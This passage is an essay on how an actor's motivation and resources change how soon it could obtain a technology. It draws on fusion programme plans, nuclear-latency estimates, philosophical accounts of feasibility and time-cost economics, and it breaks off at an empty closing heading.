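# How an Actor's Motivation and Resources Change the Distance to a Technology

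## What it means to call a technology near or far

Governments, investors and arms controllers often ask how far away a technology is, usually expecting an answer in years. The answer depends partly on how much of the technology nobody yet understands and how long each stage of the work takes. It also depends on the actor, meaning the person, group, company or state that might pursue it. Actors differ in motivation, which is how much they will give up or risk to get the technology, including whether they try at all. They also differ in resources, which are the money, people, equipment, materials and knowledge they can use. A small laboratory and a determined government can therefore face very different waits for the same technology. This matters in AI policy, where many decisions rest on a guess about when some company or state could have a model capable of, for example, a serious cyberattack.

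Home internet shows the same thing on a small scale. Jared Mauch, a network architect in rural Michigan, wanted a fast connection to his house. AT&T's service was very slow, and Comcast asked for $50,000 up front to extend its cable. According to *Fed up with poor broadband access, he started his own fiber internet* (MPR News, 2022), he instead founded a fibre-optic internet company in 2017, secured permits in 2019 and opened for business in August 2020. He spent about $300,000 of his own money, six times what Comcast had asked, but by 2022 he had 71 customers and was breaking even.

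About 8,000 households in Mauch's county still lacked reliable broadband in 2020. Fibre was as mature for them as for Mauch, but he already knew how internet providers work, and he thought anyone else would need two or three people to cover the same skills. Comcast had far more resources and could presumably have reached his house sooner, but big providers often see no return on running a long cable to a few rural homes. So fibre was about three years away for Mauch. Most of his neighbours could not have got it on their own, though he later began connecting some of them for about $200 each.

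### Time, cost and unsolved steps

"Far" can mean that a technology will take a long time, that it will cost a lot, or that nobody yet knows how to do some part of it. These often go together, but not always. Mauch's network had no unsolved steps and still took three years and $300,000. In this report, "distance" without qualification means the time a given actor would need to obtain the technology, counted from when it decides to try.

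NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, a handbook appendix, separates some of these measures into two assessments. The first gives a technology readiness level, which rates what engineers have already demonstrated and under what conditions. The second estimates how hard it will be to raise that level, and planners use it to set budgets and schedules. The readiness level alone can't show how much work remains, because a system takes the level of its least mature component. A spacecraft with one unproven part and a spacecraft with ten can have the same level but need very different amounts of work. The level also depends on how the hardware is used. Equipment that has already flown drops from level 9 to level 5, at least initially, when a new project puts it into a different design and environment.

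The measures can also give opposite results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines dozens of ways countries could check whether others were keeping to an agreement on AI. It gives most of them both a feasibility rating and an estimate in years. "High" feasibility means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, but fewer than 200 experts could likely manage it in a year. "Low" covers very difficult technical projects and anything particularly intractable politically.

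A registry of who owns which AI chips rates High and would take less than a year. Locating chips by timing their replies to servers around the world also rates High, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take two to four years. Building secure cryptographic functions into chips rates only Medium, yet they estimate one to three years. The ranges overlap, so the exact order matters little, but the option with the smaller technical hurdle may well arrive later. The estimates cover implementation as well as design, and even a well-understood design still has to be manufactured. If a mechanism needs new AI chips, it takes more than a year for them to make up a large fraction of the chips in use.

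Scher and Thiergart base all these figures on the assumption that governments want to curb the risks of AI about as strongly as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They state this assumption explicitly, which is unusual. Many mechanisms would need thousands of people to implement, and they assume that those people will be found. They call these assumptions "very optimistic" and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly. They also warn against being too pessimistic. An AI company may use one method over another because it saves some money, but that is not evidence that a state could not use the other.

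The scale is flawed because it assumes strong political will but also counts political obstacles in its Low rating. A Low on its own could therefore mean a hard engineering problem or a reluctant government. Even so, readers who think the assumption is too generous know exactly what to adjust, which they wouldn't with most published dates.

### Plain and conditional forecasts

Estimates like these are conditional forecasts. They give the time a technology would take if a stated actor made a stated effort, such as "five years after a state commits 10 billion dollars". Anyone who gives a plain forecast, such as "by 2035", has to guess both how hard the technology is and how hard people will try, but reports only the resulting date. Two engineers who agree about every technical detail can give dates decades apart because one expects a large programme and the other doesn't.

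Dates for advanced AI are mostly given in the plain form. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the latest large expert survey as of early 2026 put the median date for high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) at 2047. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put their central estimates for artificial general intelligence in the 2030s. The survey's median was 13 years earlier than it had been a year before. The median alone doesn't show whether the experts had come to think the problem was easier or to expect more money to go into it.

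Some surveys do state a condition, but people tend to drop it when they repeat the result. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an old survey whose answer options began with the year 2012. The survey asked respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the overall median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040. Even when quoted, that assumption is incomplete, because it rules out a catastrophe but leaves each respondent to imagine how much effort goes into AI.

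Fusion power is the best-documented case of people talking past each other in this way. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gave no single date for a demonstration reactor. It said the pace depended on results in physics and engineering, and also on the country's need for fusion, the priority of the work and its funding. Others would decide the last three, so the plan set out five levels of effort.

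| Level of effort | What it would involve | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Support at an arbitrary level, to build basic understanding | Perhaps never |
| II. Moderately expanding | New projects wait until there is money for them | Early 21st century |
| III. Aggressive | New projects start when the science justifies them | Late 1990s |
| IV. Accelerated | Work on a great many problems in parallel, with money a secondary limit | Early to mid-1990s |
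| V. Maximum effective effort | Immediate approval of all reasonable requests | Around 1990 |

The planners estimated the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars, and thought that with such funding a reactor could start up anywhere between 1993 and 2005, depending on near-term budgets and on progress. This is another case in which the time to a technology could vary, here by twelve years, while the total cost stayed about the same.

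The money did not come. Congress wrote the plan's goal into law in 1980, but Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, records that the government never implemented the law's provisions. Stephen Dean had chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, so he is not a neutral source, but the budget figures support his account. In 1995, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that a presidential panel had called a demonstration reactor by about 2025 reasonable "if the necessary funds are available". The Department of Energy's plan then called for $366 million in fiscal 1996. Congress provided $244 million, cut that to $225 million the following year, and told the department to give up its schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. This closely matches the 1976 description of Level I, under which a practical reactor might never appear.

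In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) looks back on 60 years in the field and recalls that the reactor was 10 years away when the programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away after 20 years, and 30 years away after 30. Taken as plain forecasts, these failed. But Stewart Prager, then head of the Princeton fusion laboratory, told HuffPost that the old documents set out what the work would cost and that the money "was never nearly delivered", though he granted that the pioneers had not appreciated how hard the problem was.

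Prager is right that nobody tried the faster schedules. But that means they can't be counted as successes, and a forecast can't be proved wrong if its conditions are never met. The closest test is laser fusion, which Congress funded much more generously in the 1990s because of its use in weapons research. HuffPost reports that the program's giant laser in California fell five years behind schedule, went three times over budget and missed its 2012 goal of a self-sustaining reaction. Money alone does not settle the technical questions, and some of the optimism in the old plans was probably unfounded.

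The confusion is likely to continue. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, blames "sub-critical" funding for the long delay and says the field now speaks of a "decadal timescale", which still depends on sustained investment and technical progress. Those conditions will be lost when somebody shortens the phrase to "fusion in ten years".

In security policy, estimates often leave out the condition that the actor decides to build the weapon. At a US Senate hearing in April 2010, a general testified that Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb within a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Yes Virginia, Three to Five Years* (2010) describes what followed. Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chair, feared the next day's headline would be that "Iran could get a weapon in a year", and asked how long a weapon would take "should they make a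 decision today". General James Cartwright said three to five years, if Iran worked on the uranium and the weapon at the same time. Senator John McCain said he was astonished, because every report he had seen gave a year to eighteen months.

Part of the trouble was that the senators were hearing about two different things, the material and the bomb. But Levin's phrase about a decision matters as much. INSS's *How Close is Iran to a Nuclear Bomb?* reports that a decade later, in October 2020, Israeli military intelligence estimated that Iran would need two years to build a bomb once it decided to break out. This was not a prediction that Iran would have a bomb in October 2022, because the two years would start only when Iran made that decision.

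### Adding the decision to the work

The date on which a technology first exists therefore depends on when each actor decides to try, and on how long each one then needs. Write Dᵢ for the time until actor i decides and Lᵢ for the time it needs after that. The first arrival is the smallest of the sums:

T = minᵢ (Dᵢ + Lᵢ)

Suppose three actors might build some device.

| Actor | Years until it decides (D) | Years it then needs (L) | Years until it has the device |
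|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| State | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Hobby group | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The state builds the device first, in 7 years, even though the company has a three-year head start. If the state never decides to build it, its D is infinite and the company builds the device first, in 8 years. The state's decision affects the arrival date only if it comes within the next four years. Doubling the hobby group's speed does not change the date. An analyst who surveyed only the people now working on the device would estimate 8 years, because the survey would leave out the state.

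The real values of D and L are uncertain, and this tends to make the first arrival earlier. Suppose two companies start now, and each independently has an even chance of needing 4 years or 12. Each needs 8 years on average, but both need 12 only a quarter of the time, so the first arrival comes after 6 years on average. The gain disappears if both companies depend on the same unsolved problem, since then they are fast or slow together.

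Motivation mainly affects D. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes countries, among them Argentina, Germany and Taiwan, that had the potential to make a bomb and used that potential as a threat to deter attack or gain influence. A Yugoslav general said openly that whether his country would start making atomic bombs depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Such a state may have a short L and a D that never ends. Resources mainly affect L, as they did for Mauch, who had the professional knowledge himself and didn't have to hire someone for it.

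Resources can also shorten D, and motivation can shorten L. Mauch decided to try partly because he had "every reason to believe" he could do the work, so his resources shortened his D. A strongly motivated actor may shorten L by running a crash programme, spending heavily and accepting waste to finish sooner. Motivation can also bring in resources: Paz-Soldan notes that fusion budgets roughly followed the price of oil, sometimes with a delay. NSSPI's *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a project at Texas A&M University, set out to combine a state's motivations, willingness to spend, technology and resources into a single estimate of how long it would take to get a nuclear weapon. A single figure is convenient, but it doesn't show whether a state is far from a bomb because it can't build one or because it doesn't want to.

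The two cases call for different policies, and a policy aimed at one term of the formula can move the other in the wrong direction. Mauroni (2026), in *Iran's Nuclear Options*, discusses Ken Campbell's analysis of Iran's programme after seven months of war. Campbell thinks the central question is now whether the war has given Tehran more reason to finish a weapon, rather than how much damage the bombing did. An attack that adds two years to L but takes three years off D brings the bomb a year closer.

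## Is feasibility relative to who is trying?

If we add the time until an actor decides to pursue a technology to the time it then needs to get it, we treat wanting the technology and being able to get it as separate. Philosophers have argued about whether they are, usually while discussing what makes a plan feasible. A plan is "feasible" in this sense if some actor could achieve it in practice, a stricter test than whether the laws of nature allow it. Most philosophers agree that feasibility depends on the means of whoever is trying, but they disagree much more about whether it also depends on how much that actor wants to succeed.

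### Physically possible, and possible for someone

In *Technology and Epistemic Possibility*, Record distinguishes physical possibility from technological possibility. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature don't rule it out, so physical possibility is the same for everyone. A course of action is technologically possible for a particular person or group if they have access to the material and conceptual means to do it. Fusion experiments have been physically possible for billions of years, as starlight shows, but scientists could perform them only after advances such as the reactors of the 1950s and 1960s.

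Material means include whatever the actor has or "can beg, borrow, or steal". Conceptual means are the ideas the work requires. Someone who wants to span a river with an iron bridge needs iron and the idea that its properties are useful for making trusses. The bridge would fail without the iron, and nobody would attempt it without the idea. If an actor wrongly believes that a project is beyond it, the project is still technologically possible for that actor, though it will probably never start.

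Record's main example is a disagreement between two historians about ENIAC, an electronic computer that was just coming into operation in late 1945. For physicists working on nuclear bombs, fission experiments were too dangerous and expensive, and dozens of the world's best mathematicians had failed to solve the equations. That left brute-force calculation, in particular the Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers to simulate a process many times. Peter Galison argues that nothing could have replaced ENIAC for this work, while John Agar argues that people usually proposed computers for jobs that the older methods could still have done.

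A human with pencil and paper could follow any instruction that ENIAC followed, but much more slowly. In a typical comparison from the time, ENIAC took 60 milliseconds to do a calculation that would take a person seven hours. That is 420,000 times as fast, though printing the result took 30 seconds, which cut the advantage to 840 times. ENIAC's advantage over the punched-card machines used in the bomb work was smaller. One problem in simulating an implosion took those machines a full month, running day and night, even after Richard Feynman's group had cut the time by two thirds. John von Neumann estimated that ENIAC could follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each in about five hours. These were different calculations, so the ratio of about 150 to one is only a rough guide.

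Record tends to side with Galison, because he thinks a quick estimate made before ENIAC would have shown no advantage in running Monte Carlo by the old methods. Mathematicians had known the idea for decades, but ENIAC made the work fast enough to turn a useless method into a practical one for people with a deadline. Agar's position looks better for an actor with no deadline, who could have hired more human computers and waited.

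Record deliberately defines technological possibility broadly enough to include courses of action that would take a long time, exhaust the actor's material resources and tax its creative faculties. In this sense, dunking is possible for a basketball player who can't dunk now but could learn to with months of training. "Possible for this actor" is therefore a much weaker claim than "this actor has a short path", which means the actor could soon complete a route with means it has or can get. By Record's standard, a fibre network was arguably possible for some of Jared Mauch's neighbours in Michigan too, but their path would have been long because they would have needed to borrow enough money and study for years.

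### Leaving the actor's own will out

Guillery's *The Concept of Feasibility* takes two cases from Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood that show why motivation is harder to deal with than means. In the first, a lazy parent is very unlikely to get out of bed at the weekend to watch a daughter's hockey games, but it would be strange to call going to the games infeasible. In the second, a person with no medical training could, by sheer luck, make exactly the right movements to perform brain surgery, but it would be just as strange to call the surgery feasible. Brennan and Southwood concluded that an action is feasible if the agent would have a reasonable probability of success on trying, so going to the games is feasible for the parent and the surgery is infeasible for the untrained person.

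Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, build on this idea and split it into two tests, one categorical and one comparative. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes versions of both in symbols, where O is an outcome and A is an action that some agent could take:

Binary test: O is feasible if and only if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one A

Scalar test: the feasibility of O = P(O | A_max)

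P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and A_max is the available action that makes the outcome most likely. A hard constraint removes an action from the available ones. Some hard constraints never change, such as the laws of nature. Others are temporary or apply to one agent, such as the absolute limit of a construction project's budget (Lawford-Smith, like Record, allows for begging, stealing and borrowing). Soft constraints, such as existing institutions or a country's culture, only make success less likely.

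What counts as feasible under these tests depends on the agent's means. A fruit-pickers' union can clear a vineyard before the grapes go bad, while a lone picker has almost no chance however hard she works. But the tests leave out the agent's own motivation, since they assume that the agent takes the action. Other people's motivation does count, as part of the agent's circumstances. In 2012 Lawford-Smith judged it highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in as immigrants, because Australia depended on Kim to let them go.

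Feasibility therefore depends a good deal on where one draws the boundary of the actor. When Congress gave the American fusion programme less money than the Department of Energy's plan called for, its reluctance was a soft constraint on the department, much like a shortage of steel. For the United States as a whole, the same reluctance was a lack of will, which Lawford-Smith would ignore. A fusion reactor could thus be more feasible for the country than for the department in charge of building it. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin 2017) quotes Tomlin's remark that "individual won'ts lead (in some sense) to collective can'ts". States and companies are made up of many people, so what they want often can't be cleanly separated from what they can do.

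Lawford-Smith attaches a time period to feasibility, so her scalar test converts easily into a measure of distance. Take the best action open to an actor, and lengthen the period until the chance of success reaches some chosen level, say one half:

L = the smallest t for which P(O by time t | A_max) ≥ ½

This is the time the actor needs after its decision to begin. More money or staff can shorten it by adding better actions to the list. A stronger wish to begin makes no difference, because the formula applies to an actor that has already begun.

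The weak point is that "trying" can mean very different amounts of effort. In Hamlin's example of running 100 metres in a given time, a runner might try by going as fast as possible on the day or by training full-time for years beforehand. An actor at any of the five levels of effort in the 1976 fusion plan could likewise claim to be trying. Even after an actor decides to try, its motivation therefore still affects L through how much it will give up. A forecast of what would happen "if they tried" is incomplete unless it specifies the level of effort.

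### Counting will as one resource among others

Wiens (2012), in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, objects that people often call something infeasible because nobody will do it. He quotes an economist who thought it "more politically feasible" to close tax loopholes than to raise taxes on American millionaires. Readers would take this to be about whether Congress will act, not how easily it could change a tax rate if it tried. An analysis that assumes people try misses the obstacles that stop them from trying.

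Wiens's alternative begins with a shopper who has $100. Good A costs $5, B costs $10 and C costs $15. The shopper can buy three of A, four of B and three of C, which comes to exactly $100, but five of each would cost $150 and is infeasible. The shopper could also buy 20 of A or 10 of B, but not both. Wiens extends this to an all-purpose budget that includes technology, institutions and motivation as well as money. A plan might need 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology, 10 of cultural assets and $15 million, though he admits that the units are absurd. The plan is feasible only if all its requirements can be met together, because using a resource for one may leave too little for another.

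Resources in this budget can also change form. A government can turn some of its wealth into motivation by using money and institutions to give people incentives. It can also invest political will now in institutions that make cooperation easier later. Wiens calls a stock of resources attainable if an actor could reach it from its present stock through such conversions and investments. An outcome is infeasible if no attainable stock would let the actor achieve it. One outcome is more feasible than another if it puts less strain on the present stock.

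Guillery finds a problem with the version of this account that Wiens published in 2015. If the account allows only one conversion, it excludes quite easy two-stage plans, such as changing public opinion to raise money for a policy, but if it allows any number, it includes almost everything, even changes that everyone would call unrealistic. This is a serious problem for a definition that has to separate the feasible from the infeasible. It matters less for measuring distance, which requires no cut-off, and much of what we want to know there is how many conversions an actor still has to make and how long each will take. Guillery also points out that the 2015 version treats an attainable stock as necessary for feasibility but not sufficient, since the lucky amateur surgeon has all the resources he needs.

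The two sides also disagree about chance. A gambler at a roulette wheel has a 47.4 percent chance of doubling her money by betting on black and a 31.6 percent chance of tripling it by betting on a dozen numbers. On the conditional-probability view, doubling is more feasible. Wiens thinks feasibility is irrelevant here, because the gambler can't influence the wheel. He traces the disagreement to whether feasibility measures the risk of failing or the cost of succeeding, and concedes that there is no decisive argument for either answer.

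A laboratory can't choose which of its ideas will work, but it can improve its chance of success by trying more of them. Guillery describes a snooker player who makes a tricky shot about one time in eight, and says that the shot is infeasible for the player in a single attempt but can count as feasible given about eight. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in eight is about 66 percent. An actor that can pay for eight attempts is therefore much more likely to succeed than an equally skilled one that can pay for only one, and if it can make all eight at once, they take no longer than a single attempt.

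### The reluctant dancer

The standard test for these accounts is David Estlund's example of dancing like a chicken in front of one's boss. In *Feasibility*, Stemplowska (2016) imagines dancing in front of her students instead. She admits that enough money would persuade her, but asks readers to suppose that nothing anyone could do would. The dance is then almost certain not to happen, but it is surely feasible, because she only has to put her hands under her arms and start.

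The conditional-probability view gets this right, because she would succeed if she tried. The budget view has trouble here, because if motivation is a resource and she can't obtain any, then no stock of resources she can attain is enough for the dance, and it is infeasible. Wiens can avoid this result, because his framework allows an analyst to assess technological or economic feasibility alone and leave out motivation. But then the analyst has to decide whether to count motivation, and the framework provides no way to tell which choice is correct.

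Another of Stemplowska's cases favours the budget view. Suppose the goal is for everyone on Earth who can touch their own nose to do so next Tuesday. Billions of people have no way of learning that they are supposed to do it, so the goal can't be highly feasible, or more feasible than a football team carrying out a plan to score. Yet the conditional view implies both, because nearly everyone would succeed if they all tried. On the budget view, the missing means of coordination is a missing resource. The case matters for technology because a national programme also needs thousands of people to act together, and assuming that "the country tries" can hide most of the work of organising them.

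There are also people who can't bring themselves to try. Someone with a severe phobia may be unable to step onto a plank over a chasm, and most people eventually become so exhausted that no reward would keep them awake. Stemplowska therefore replaces trying with incentives. On her account, an action is feasible if some conceivable incentive would get the agent to try and would make success likely. The incentive doesn't have to be available in the real world, so it could even be immortality. A person who would refuse any reward because she thinks the action is wrong still counts as able to do it.

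She adds that the offer of the incentive must not supply the knowledge of how to do the thing. Two people sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each has 1,000 numbered buttons, and they can save a life only by pressing the same number. No reward makes the rescue feasible for them, because they would still have to guess however much they wanted to succeed. A state that lacks a crucial piece of knowledge is in a similar position at the start of its programme, although it can usually spend money on finding out.

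The incentives account helps separate difficulty from costliness, a distinction Stemplowska takes from G. A. Cohen. Carrying a friend by bicycle from Oxford to Heathrow is difficult, but not costly for someone who likes the friend. Kissing a frog is easy but costly, because it's disgusting. She thinks feasibility should depend on difficulty, not costliness. By this test, extending a cable to Mauch's house was feasible for Comcast all along, since the company had named a price for doing it and the obstacle was who would pay.

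Guillery objects that a stubborn person might resolve to finish a project of no moral importance and refuse every conceivable reward for giving it up, yet she could easily stop if she wanted to. Technology forecasters face a more practical problem. The account can show that a state's reluctance is not a real inability, but forecasters also need to know which incentives that state will actually face, because an incentive that nobody can offer won't lead anyone to build anything.

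### Several questions behind one word

The search for one correct meaning of "feasible" now looks unpromising. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, sorts the existing accounts into those based on cost, possibility, probability and people's dispositions to try and succeed. He does not think we can choose between them by looking at ordinary language, because competent speakers use "feasible" both in ways that take the agent's will into account and in ways that don't. He proposes that feasibility judgments serve to pick out the actions worth deliberating about. There is no point in deciding when to do something one can't do at all.

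Guillery concludes, more radically, that "feasible" has several legitimate meanings, depending on which facts the speaker holds fixed. A sensible person asked whether participatory democracy is feasible might reply, "holding fixed what?" A small party that wants to pass a law through the present parliament has to take public opinion and the other parties as given. If the same party plans a long campaign to change public opinion, it can't reasonably treat that opinion as fixed. Its goal might still be infeasible, but only because of something more fundamental, such as human nature.

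*A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) explains what people use these different meanings of feasibility for. People assigning blame should ignore an agent's mere unwillingness, or anyone could escape an obligation by not feeling like meeting it. Lawford-Smith left will out for this reason: "we don't want to let agents off the moral hook". When the aim is prediction, unwillingness should count like any other obstacle. Carey imagines campaigners against the death penalty who know that voters respond better to its expense than to arguments about human dignity. The voters could be moved by dignity, and perhaps deserve criticism if they aren't, but campaigners who plan on persuading them that way are likely to lose.

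Carey's distinction explains much of the dispute between Wiens and his opponents. The conditional view began as a theory about obligation, and it serves that purpose fairly well. But for someone estimating when a rival will have a weapon, it is irrelevant whether the rival could be blamed for not building it, and the chance that the rival will never start is a major part of the estimate.

Feasibility can also change over time. Hamlin distinguishes absolute feasibility, which depends on the true laws of science and the resources that exist, from relative feasibility, which depends on what people know and can use at a particular time. Space flight was absolutely feasible but relatively infeasible in the early twentieth century, and by the end of the century it was feasible in both senses. The same distinction applies to motivation. An act is absolutely feasible if a human being could have the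 attitudes it requires, but relatively feasible only if it could result from attitudes people have now or could plausibly come to have.

Hamlin's version has an advantage over simply counting will or ignoring it, because it includes how will changes. It also shows how wanting something can alter what is feasible. If no vaccine exists for a disease, eradicating it is relatively infeasible, but the wish to eradicate it may lead a government to pay for the research that produces a vaccine. Those resources are then unavailable for other uses, just as an athlete who trains full-time for the 100 metres can't put the same effort into other things. A state with several urgent programmes has the same difficulty on a larger scale.

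### Forecasts with no actor in them

Writing about the future often leaves out who is trying. Hopster's *Future value change* separates realistic possibilities from fanciful ones. The paper is about how moral values may change, but he intends the lesson to apply more broadly to work on the ethics of technology. A real possibility is something that could develop from the state of the world at a given time. A realistic possibility is one that people judge to be real to the best of their knowledge. That judgment requires some positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent, as well as the absence of anything they know that rules the possibility out.

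Hopster says that a possibility becomes more remote the harder it is to realise, but he does not say for whom. Every actor's motivation and resources are part of the state of the world, so in principle the assessment already includes them, but a single rating of difficulty tends to hide them. An analyst in 1976 who rated a fusion reactor "fairly remote" would have left out the most useful part of the planners' estimate, which was how much the date depended on effort.

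Hopster's discussion of climate research suggests a better practice, which is to state what people do as a condition. Climate scientists do this when they project global temperature separately for different scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. These projections are conditional forecasts, like the fusion plan. Hopster adds that when uncertainty is deep and the possible harm is great, decision-makers may learn more from checking whether a dangerous outcome is realistic than from estimating its exact probability. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rated the overturning of the Atlantic gulf stream this century as highly unlikely. Hopster thinks it probably still meets his criteria for a realistic possibility, and the major harm it would likely cause gives decision-makers a separate reason to attend to it.

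Other climate researchers do make feasibility depend on the actor. Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the Political Feasibility of Climate Change Mitigation Pathways*, define "feasible" as "do-able under realistic assumptions", and ask for whom an action is feasible as well as when and where. They compare the costs of an action with the actor's capacity to bear them. In their view, research that concentrates on benefits and motivation confuses what is feasible with what is desirable. Their account is close to Wiens's budget without motivation, and it suits a field in which almost every government says it wants the result.

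Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is at the opposite extreme, since it doesn't depend on any particular actor or date. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If this is true, then in the very long run only physical possibility limits which of these capabilities people obtain, and the differences between a small laboratory and a rich state affect only who obtains them first and when.

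The conjecture is more plausible than it may seem, because it requires only one group with enough means and determination, not humanity as a whole, and over centuries there will be many groups. But a small group that badly wants a technology may have to wait until the price falls, and people who could afford it earlier may not want it, so "eventually" could mean ten years or a thousand. Waiting can't refute the conjecture, since its defenders can always say that development hasn't finished.

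### When unwillingness counts as distance

These arguments are all consistent with the claim that the time from decision to success depends on resources. Record, Lawford-Smith and Wiens disagree about much, but on all three accounts an actor with better equipment, more staff or more knowledge can have options that another lacks. The time also depends on how hard an actor tries after deciding, so an estimate has to state the level of effort as well as the budget.

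Whether an actor's unwillingness to start counts as distance depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose a state could build some weapon in two years but has no intention of doing so. A neighbour planning its defences needs the two-year estimate, because it would have at most two years' warning if the state changed its mind, and less if it noticed the change late. A company deciding whether to develop a countermeasure for sale wants to know when customers will need one. That estimate may be almost irrelevant to the company, which would do better to study the state's politics. If both ask an expert how far away the weapon is, they may get the same answer, and at least one of them will probably misuse it.

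## How spending more shortens development time, and where it stops

Once an actor decides to develop a technology, the time it needs depends partly on how much it spends, so a useful estimate has to include how many years extra money would save. Economists took up this problem in the early 1960s, when the United States was buying missiles and aircraft in a hurry. M. J. Peck and F. M. Scherer, who studied those weapons projects, described a trade-off in which managers can usually finish sooner by spending more, but each further month they save costs more than the last.

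### Why speed gets more expensive

Extra spending saves less and less time, most obviously because of diminishing returns, since the tenth engineer on a task usually adds less than the second. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, showed that uncertainty has a similar effect even if every engineer is equally useful. He imagined a laboratory with several possible approaches to a problem, where each costs the same, takes one period (a year, say) and has the same independent chance of working. Only one needs to succeed. A laboratory that tries them one at a time can stop when one works and save the cost of the rest, while a laboratory that tries them all at once has to pay for every approach before it knows whether any of them works.

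Suppose there are ten independent approaches, each with a 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89 percent regardless of the schedule on which they are tried, but the schedule greatly affects the time and cost.

| Schedule | Expected years until a success or the end of the list | Expected number of approaches paid for |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Two a year | 2.5 | 5.0 |
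| Five a year | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| All ten at once | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Trying two approaches a year instead of one saves two years and adds the cost of half an approach, while trying ten a year instead of five saves only four months and adds the cost of more than three approaches.

Speed also costs more for an actor that can't accept failure. Scherer compared trying every approach in one period with spreading the work over 25. The fastest schedule cost about 1.4 times as much as the slow one if the laboratory wanted an even chance of success, and 4.3 times as much if it wanted to be 99 percent sure. The gap grew because the laboratory had to pay for many approaches that it probably would never have reached on the slow schedule.

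General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, disputed the trade-off between time and cost, insisting that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, interprets his objection as a point about overheads. Managers, offices and test sites cost money every month a project lasts, so a slow enough project can cost more than a faster one. On Peck and Scherer's curve, costs therefore rise again for very slow projects.

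Richard Nelson, another economist, published an example in 1961 in which speed is free for a different reason. An air force wants a new fighter and can build prototypes for $10 million each, which takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million. If none does, the air force has to develop a poor design, which needs another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the fighter takes 58 months and costs $90 million on average. With two built side by side, it takes 51 months and costs $88 million, because the air force is less likely to be stuck with a poor design. Adding more prototypes saves more time but raises the cost, to 46 months and $91 million with three and 44 months and $96 million with four.

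Scherer points out that Nelson left out a sequential plan, in which the air force builds a second prototype only if the first disappoints, and a third only if the second does. This costs $80 million on average but takes 66 months. So there is still a trade-off between cost and time, although an air force that commits to a single design pays more than necessary and also waits longer.

How much an actor should spend to finish a technology sooner depends on what the technology is worth to it each year. In one of Scherer's calculations, each approach costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of working, and success brings in $25,000 a year. If a laboratory has to try every approach in the first year, the most profitable number is 108. If it can use two years, it should plan on 174 and stop early if one works. The two-year plan takes about five months longer on average, but it is substantially more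 profitable and raises the chance of success from 66 to 83 percent. An ordinary company would therefore develop the technology more slowly than it could. A government that valued each year of use at many times $25,000 would run far more approaches at once, even if its scientists and equipment were no better.

### Evidence from real innovations

These are models, and Scherer conceded that the real trade-off is exceptionally hard to measure, because nobody runs the same project twice at different speeds. Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, relied on managers' estimates instead. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) analysed curves of cost against time for 29 product innovations. They examined each curve's elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when the schedule shrinks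 by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, taking 10 percent off the schedule would add about 15 percent to the cost. They also calculated the duration that would have maximised each project's expected profit and compared it with the actual duration. The managers were estimating costs for hypothetical faster and slower versions of the projects, so the curves are weaker evidence than they may look.

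David Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977) applied the same idea to 20 projects that set up factories abroad with American technology, and also found that faster projects cost more. The elasticities were higher for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet commercialised. This is roughly what Scherer's model predicts, since uncertainty makes speed more expensive and an actor doing something new faces more of it.

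Actors don't all face the same tradeoff between time and cost, however. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, collected data from random samples of 50 Japanese and 75 American firms in six industries, measuring time from the start of applied research to the first commercial sale. According to the Japanese firms, American companies took 18 percent longer than Japanese ones and spent 23 percent more. The American firms put the gaps at 6 and 10 percent. Some of these figures are executives' guesses about their rivals, but both sides agreed that Japanese firms were, on average, both faster and cheaper. In chemicals, neither side reported much difference in speed.

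Mansfield found that Japanese firms had an advantage only when they based an innovation on technology from outside the firm rather than on their own research. He thought that overlapping project stages and better communication between departments might explain part of the advantage. An actor that is good at absorbing other people's work can therefore beat a rival that spends more, provided that work already exists.

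Mansfield also found that Japanese firms used four to eight times as many robots per worker as American firms, depending on the industry, even though the robot was largely an American invention. Japanese firms often bought robots that would return 20 percent a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30 percent or more. He estimated that Japanese firms would have used at most half as many robots if they had required the same return as American firms.

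### Ways to buy time

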